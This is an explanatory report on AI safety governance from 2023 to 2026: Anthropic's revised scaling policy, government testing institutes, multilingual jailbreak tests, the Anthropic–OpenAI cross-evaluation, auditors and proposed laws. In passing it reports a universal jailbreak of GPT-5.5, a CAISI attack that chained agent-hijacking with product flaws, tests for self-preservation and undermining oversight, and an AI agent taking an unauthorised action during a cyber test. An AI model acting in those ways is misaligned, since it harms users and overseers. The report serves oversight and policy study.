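The biggest change came in February 2026 with the third version of Anthropic's policy. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi criticises the company for dropping many earlier commitments, including its promise not to proceed if doing so would be dangerous. Anthropic argued that stopping while competitors carried on would not necessarily make the world safer.

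In exchange, Anthropic added Risk Reports, which describe the dangers of its models and what it has done about them, and a roadmap of its safety plans. GovAI thinks these make the company more transparent, although they still rely largely on Anthropic's reporting about itself. GovAI would rather see a company admit its limits than leave promises in place that it won't keep, but it worries that rivals will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own frameworks.

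Frequent revision makes it harder to hold a company to its framework. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect on 24 February, and *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) on 8 July. Some revisions are surely improvements, but under California's SB 53 developers can rewrite the framework that the law enforces, though they must publicly explain important changes.

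Thresholds are also useful only if someone can tell when a model has crossed them. OpenAI's Critical level for hacking covers a model that can attack many well-protected real systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack when given a broad goal. Shortly before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI said it couldn't rule out that the model had reached this level.

Anthropic had a similar problem with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The model had roughly reached the point where the company's tests could no longer rule out that it could do a junior researcher's job. Transformer's *Going in blind* reports that Anthropic therefore surveyed 16 employees, who decided that the model probably couldn't do the job. These employees may be good judges because they know the model well, but they also work for the company that wants to release it.

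### Governments start testing

At the British summit in November 2023, governments and leading developers agreed that governments should have a role in testing models before and after release. Britain launched AISI, then called the AI Safety Institute, at the same time (UK government, *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing*). The institute studied more than 30 frontier systems in about two years (UK AISI).

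The United States set up its own institute that year. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, but its main job of testing for dangerous abilities stayed largely the same, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models.

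Japan, Singapore, Canada and others set up AI safety institutes or gave their role to existing offices, and in November 2024 ten members formed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The network's *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* describes its first joint test, a small "proof-of-concept" led by the American, British and Singaporean institutes. The US does not appear among the participants in either of the next two exercises.

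### The same prompts in ten languages

The second exercise, presented in Paris in February 2025, tested whether a model that refuses a harmful request in English also refuses it in other languages. Singapore, Japan and Britain led it, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025).

The testers gave two open-weight models more than 6,000 translated prompts in ten languages, including English, Mandarin, Farsi, Telugu and Kiswahili. The prompts covered privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and attempts to get around the safeguards. Both an AI system and people judged the answers.

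The models' safeguards were stronger in some languages than in others. The AI judge's reliability also varied by language, which is more awkward because it limits how far the scores can be trusted. Suppose a model is given 1,000 prompts in English and 1,000 in Telugu, and gives 100 harmful answers in each language. If the AI judge flags 90 of them in English but only 50 in Telugu, the model will seem almost twice as safe in Telugu, even though it is equally harmful in both.

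The participants concluded that translators should adapt prompts to the local culture instead of translating them word for word, and that testers should try out the AI judge's instructions beforehand and give human judges clearer guidelines. These lessons are useful to any country with its own language, and one institute would have struggled to learn them alone.

The third exercise, in July 2025, moved on to AI agents, which carry out tasks instead of only answering questions. It covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity, and sought a common method for testing in many languages (Singapore AISI's *Evaluation Report on "Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains"*). The EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran the cybersecurity tests (European Commission, *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise*, 2025).

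These exercises mainly gave testers practice and didn't determine whether anyone could release a model. They began to produce shared methods that would also help countries trust each other's sandbox results.

### Who tests a new model before release?

All five leading American developers now let their government test models before release, but no American tester can refuse permission:

| Tester | What it can test | Basis | Power to delay release |
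|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI | Voluntary agreements | None |
| US security agencies | Models with advanced hacking abilities, for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them | Voluntary framework under an executive order of June 2026 | None, unless the developer agrees to wait |
| AISI | Models that developers choose to share | Voluntary agreements | None |
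| Private evaluators | Whatever their contracts allow | Contracts with developers | None known |

The executive order states that its framework does not authorise compulsory licensing (MeriTalk, *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*). The White House finalised the framework on 3 August but did not disclose the tests or the start date (Wang, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, 2026). It still had not published the framework in September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026).

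The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) both sets the threshold for dangerous hacking abilities and decides which models meet it. If the agency makes a mistake, no qualified outsider is able to notice it.

The EU is the main exception to the voluntary approach. Its AI Office can evaluate a model and restrict its sale, but developers don't need the office's approval before launching one.

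A test can improve a model even if the tester has no power over its release. In April 2026, AISI found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 after six hours of expert work. OpenAI then changed its safeguards and said the problem was solved. But Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) points out that AISI couldn't properly test the final version, so the public had only OpenAI's word that the fix worked when the model came out. The power to require a second test might be enough to address this, without giving the tester a permanent veto.

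Voluntary access is also easy to lose. In September 2026 Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved American organisations without letting AISI test it first. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reports that this was the first time AISI had missed the pre-release tests of an Anthropic model. Later that month, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until American authorities had tested them. It had dropped the request by 11 October, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026).

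AISI may be the world's best-funded government body of its kind, as Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* reports, but it still needs access to companies' models. It tested GPT-6 Astra before release, so it was never completely shut out.

### The year two rivals tested each other

In early summer 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran safety tests on the other's public models and published the results on the same day. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's half. Anthropic tested whether OpenAI's models flattered users, helped with misuse, tried to preserve themselves or could undermine human oversight. For these tests, the companies switched off some of the safeguards that normally surround the models.

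Anthropic found that OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, which reason through a problem before answering, behaved as well as its own models or better. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 did worse, especially when asked for help with something harmful, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models*. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing a result that favoured a competitor.

OpenAI (2025) published its half in parallel. In one of its tests, Anthropic's Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of a set of hard factual questions, while OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini answered more of them but also made more mistakes, which shows why such comparisons are tricky.

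Imagine two models that each get 100 questions:

| | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious model | 20 | 10 | 70 |
| Bold model | 50 | 40 | 10 |

The bold model makes four times as many mistakes as the cautious one, but also gives more than twice as many correct answers. A hospital would probably prefer the cautious model, while someone looking for ideas might choose the bold one. Without falsifying anything, a company could choose a scoring rule that favoured its own model. When two rivals publish results from different tests, readers can at least see what each rule rewards.

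The exchange covered only models that were already public, so the results came too late to affect their release. Each company also chose its own tests, probably with its own models in mind, so the tests could have made the other company's models look better or worse than they were.

The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI* reported in September 2026 that the two companies had come close to a second exchange of tests. The draft agreement was legally binding and covered only models already on sale, and neither company would keep the other's data (Wallstreetcn's *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*). Rai (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow*, described the negotiations as continuing. But according to Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, the deal fell through after reaching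 the contract stage.

There is no sign of a second exchange or of another developer joining. The companies were still willing to cooperate, since Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI was working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on other safety measures that month. But by the definitions used for other trials, the 2025 exchange has lapsed. The pilot succeeded in that both sides finished it and learned something, but nobody had made it part of the normal release process.

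### Why documents spread faster than tests

A company can copy a framework from a rival's website and adapt it in a few weeks. To copy a test, it needs a model to test, people who can run the test and a way to interpret the result, all of which are hard to get.

Developers worry that outsiders given access to their work will carry secrets to a competitor. In autumn 2026, leading developers signed an accord at the White House that commits them to independent outside auditors, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* (Tom's Guide). OpenAI then chose four evaluators, METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, and offered them access to source code, training data and unfinished models (*OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, ITPro).

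Agreeing on what evaluators could publish was harder. As late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict control over evaluators' reports, according to people who spoke to Reuters for *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, published in The Indian Express. Anthropic says this doesn't describe all its talks. It now lets evaluators it has worked with before decide what to publish, but reserves the right to approve reports from new ones. OpenAI says it removes only confidential information.

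The first evaluator to work inside Anthropic is Faculty, which belongs to the consultancy Accenture. Accenture also has a business partnership with Anthropic, and a group of evaluators argued in an open letter that no evaluator should have such ties. Faculty may well do honest work, but it has more to lose from a damning report than a firm with no other business with Anthropic.

Technology might make secrecy less of a problem. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind pilot that runs tests in cryptographically secure environments. Evaluators and developers will have less to negotiate about if neither has to reveal its secrets to the other.

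Testing AI models for some dangerous abilities involves state secrets, so testers need clearance to see classified material. Representative Josh Gottheimer argues that private evaluators lack the clearances and the capacity to replace government reviews. The Federation of American Scientists suggests using government-funded research centres such as MITRE, which already have secure facilities and don't depend on AI companies for money. This would reduce the shortage of cleared testers in the United States, but a small country may have no such centre.

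In 2025 CAISI found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that uses websites on a person's behalf. CAISI's staff first thought that attackers couldn't exploit them. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how they then combined the flaws with a trick that hijacks AI agents, producing an attack that worked about half the time. The team needed people who understood both ordinary computer security and AI agents, and few people understand both.

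Under the EU's code, developers should bring in independent evaluators for the riskiest models unless they can't find qualified ones.

**Comparable methods.** The security firm Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that the model was much better at hacking than its predecessor but solved none of the firm's hardest challenges. The same model beat AISI's hardest cyber test in every run it completed. The results don't conflict, because one test uses real software and hardware and the other a simulated company network. But a minister who read only one report could judge the danger quite differently from a minister who read only the other.

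### Five months of work, beaten at once

AISI's test, which it reported on 1 December 2026, shows what the best-equipped public tester can do and how quickly it can fall behind. AISI spent five months building a simulated network that it expected no model released in 2026 to beat, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Two OpenAI models then beat it without human help, while an older one failed every time.

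AISI needed help from the American firm SpecterOps to build this test, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the network's security, as Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports. The result is less alarming than it sounds because AISI had switched off the models' safeguards and no security team was defending the network. A setup error also gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. AISI plans to correct this and test two starting positions, according to Mathur in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*.

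The American framework gives the government up to 30 days with a new model, about a fifth of the time it took to build this test. Testers therefore have to prepare tests before they know what the model can do. If a model passes every test, they learn that it is more capable than expected but not how much more, and they need a harder test before the next model arrives.

Testing also carries risks. AISI has published a report on an AI agent that took an unauthorised action during a cyber test, and in October it described security changes to its testing environment (UK AISI). A new institute running such tests needs a secure environment as well as the tests themselves, which is another reason for a small country to work with other countries.

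Documents can be produced quickly by comparison. On 4 December, King Charles and several companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, presented ten principles for AI, about three months after a meeting at one of his Scottish houses. According to Khaleej Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026), the principles don't prescribe regulation. They may influence how people think about AI, but no company has to delay a model to comply with them.

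### Did voluntary trials prepare the ground for law or delay it?

SB 53 is the best evidence that voluntary trials made later legislation easier. Lawmakers could require frameworks that the largest developers already had, so they knew roughly what such a document contained and that companies could produce one. Industry support for regulation may also have grown with experience. OpenAI now wants Congress to adopt "mandatory, capability-based" safety requirements, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026).

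Voluntary testing could help in the same way. If a law had required government tests in 2023, almost nobody could have carried them out, but AISI and CAISI now have staff, methods and dozens of completed evaluations.

Voluntary agreements may delay legislation by letting governments claim progress without passing a law. Britain's Labour Party promised binding rules for the most powerful models before it won the 2024 election, but AISI's testing was still voluntary in September 2026. Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* reports that company leaders in the United States met President Trump that month and endorsed an approach that favours self-regulation. CAISI still had no permanent basis in law in May.

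When Governor Newsom vetoed California's AI safety bill in 2024, he objected that it set strict standards by model size without considering whether companies used the models in risky settings. He didn't cite voluntary frameworks as a reason, so the veto is weaker evidence than it may seem that such frameworks delay regulation. The EU passed its AI Act before most developers had a safety framework, which shows that regulation doesn't have to follow voluntary trials.

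Legislators required companies to publish safety frameworks, which companies already did voluntarily, and mostly left out measures companies had not accepted, such as giving an outsider the power to stop a release. Voluntary practice probably made the first laws easier to pass but also limited what they required, though nobody can know what would have happened over the past three years without the voluntary agreements.

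In September 2026 new California laws created a register of AI auditors and rules to keep them independent, but they don't require developers to have an audit, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. Some companies will probably choose one anyway because it can reduce their legal liability. The Business Software Alliance, an industry group, opposed the laws because they add a separate Californian regime while national and international standards are still developing.

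Two proposals in Congress would go further. The American AI Security Act, introduced on 10 November, would require developers to give the NSA a new model for 30 days, or 60 with an extension. Developers would generally have to follow the NSA's recommendations before release, but could go ahead if it missed its deadline. If the NSA had too few testers, the review would therefore delay release by a month or two and provide little safety.

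Anthropic's draft AI safety bill would require regular outside reviews. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the government could block a model only by persuading a federal judge that it posed a near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. That would be hard for a regulator to prove with evidence from a simulated attack. The draft would also override some state laws on the same subjects, so it could replace existing requirements with ones that are harder to enforce.
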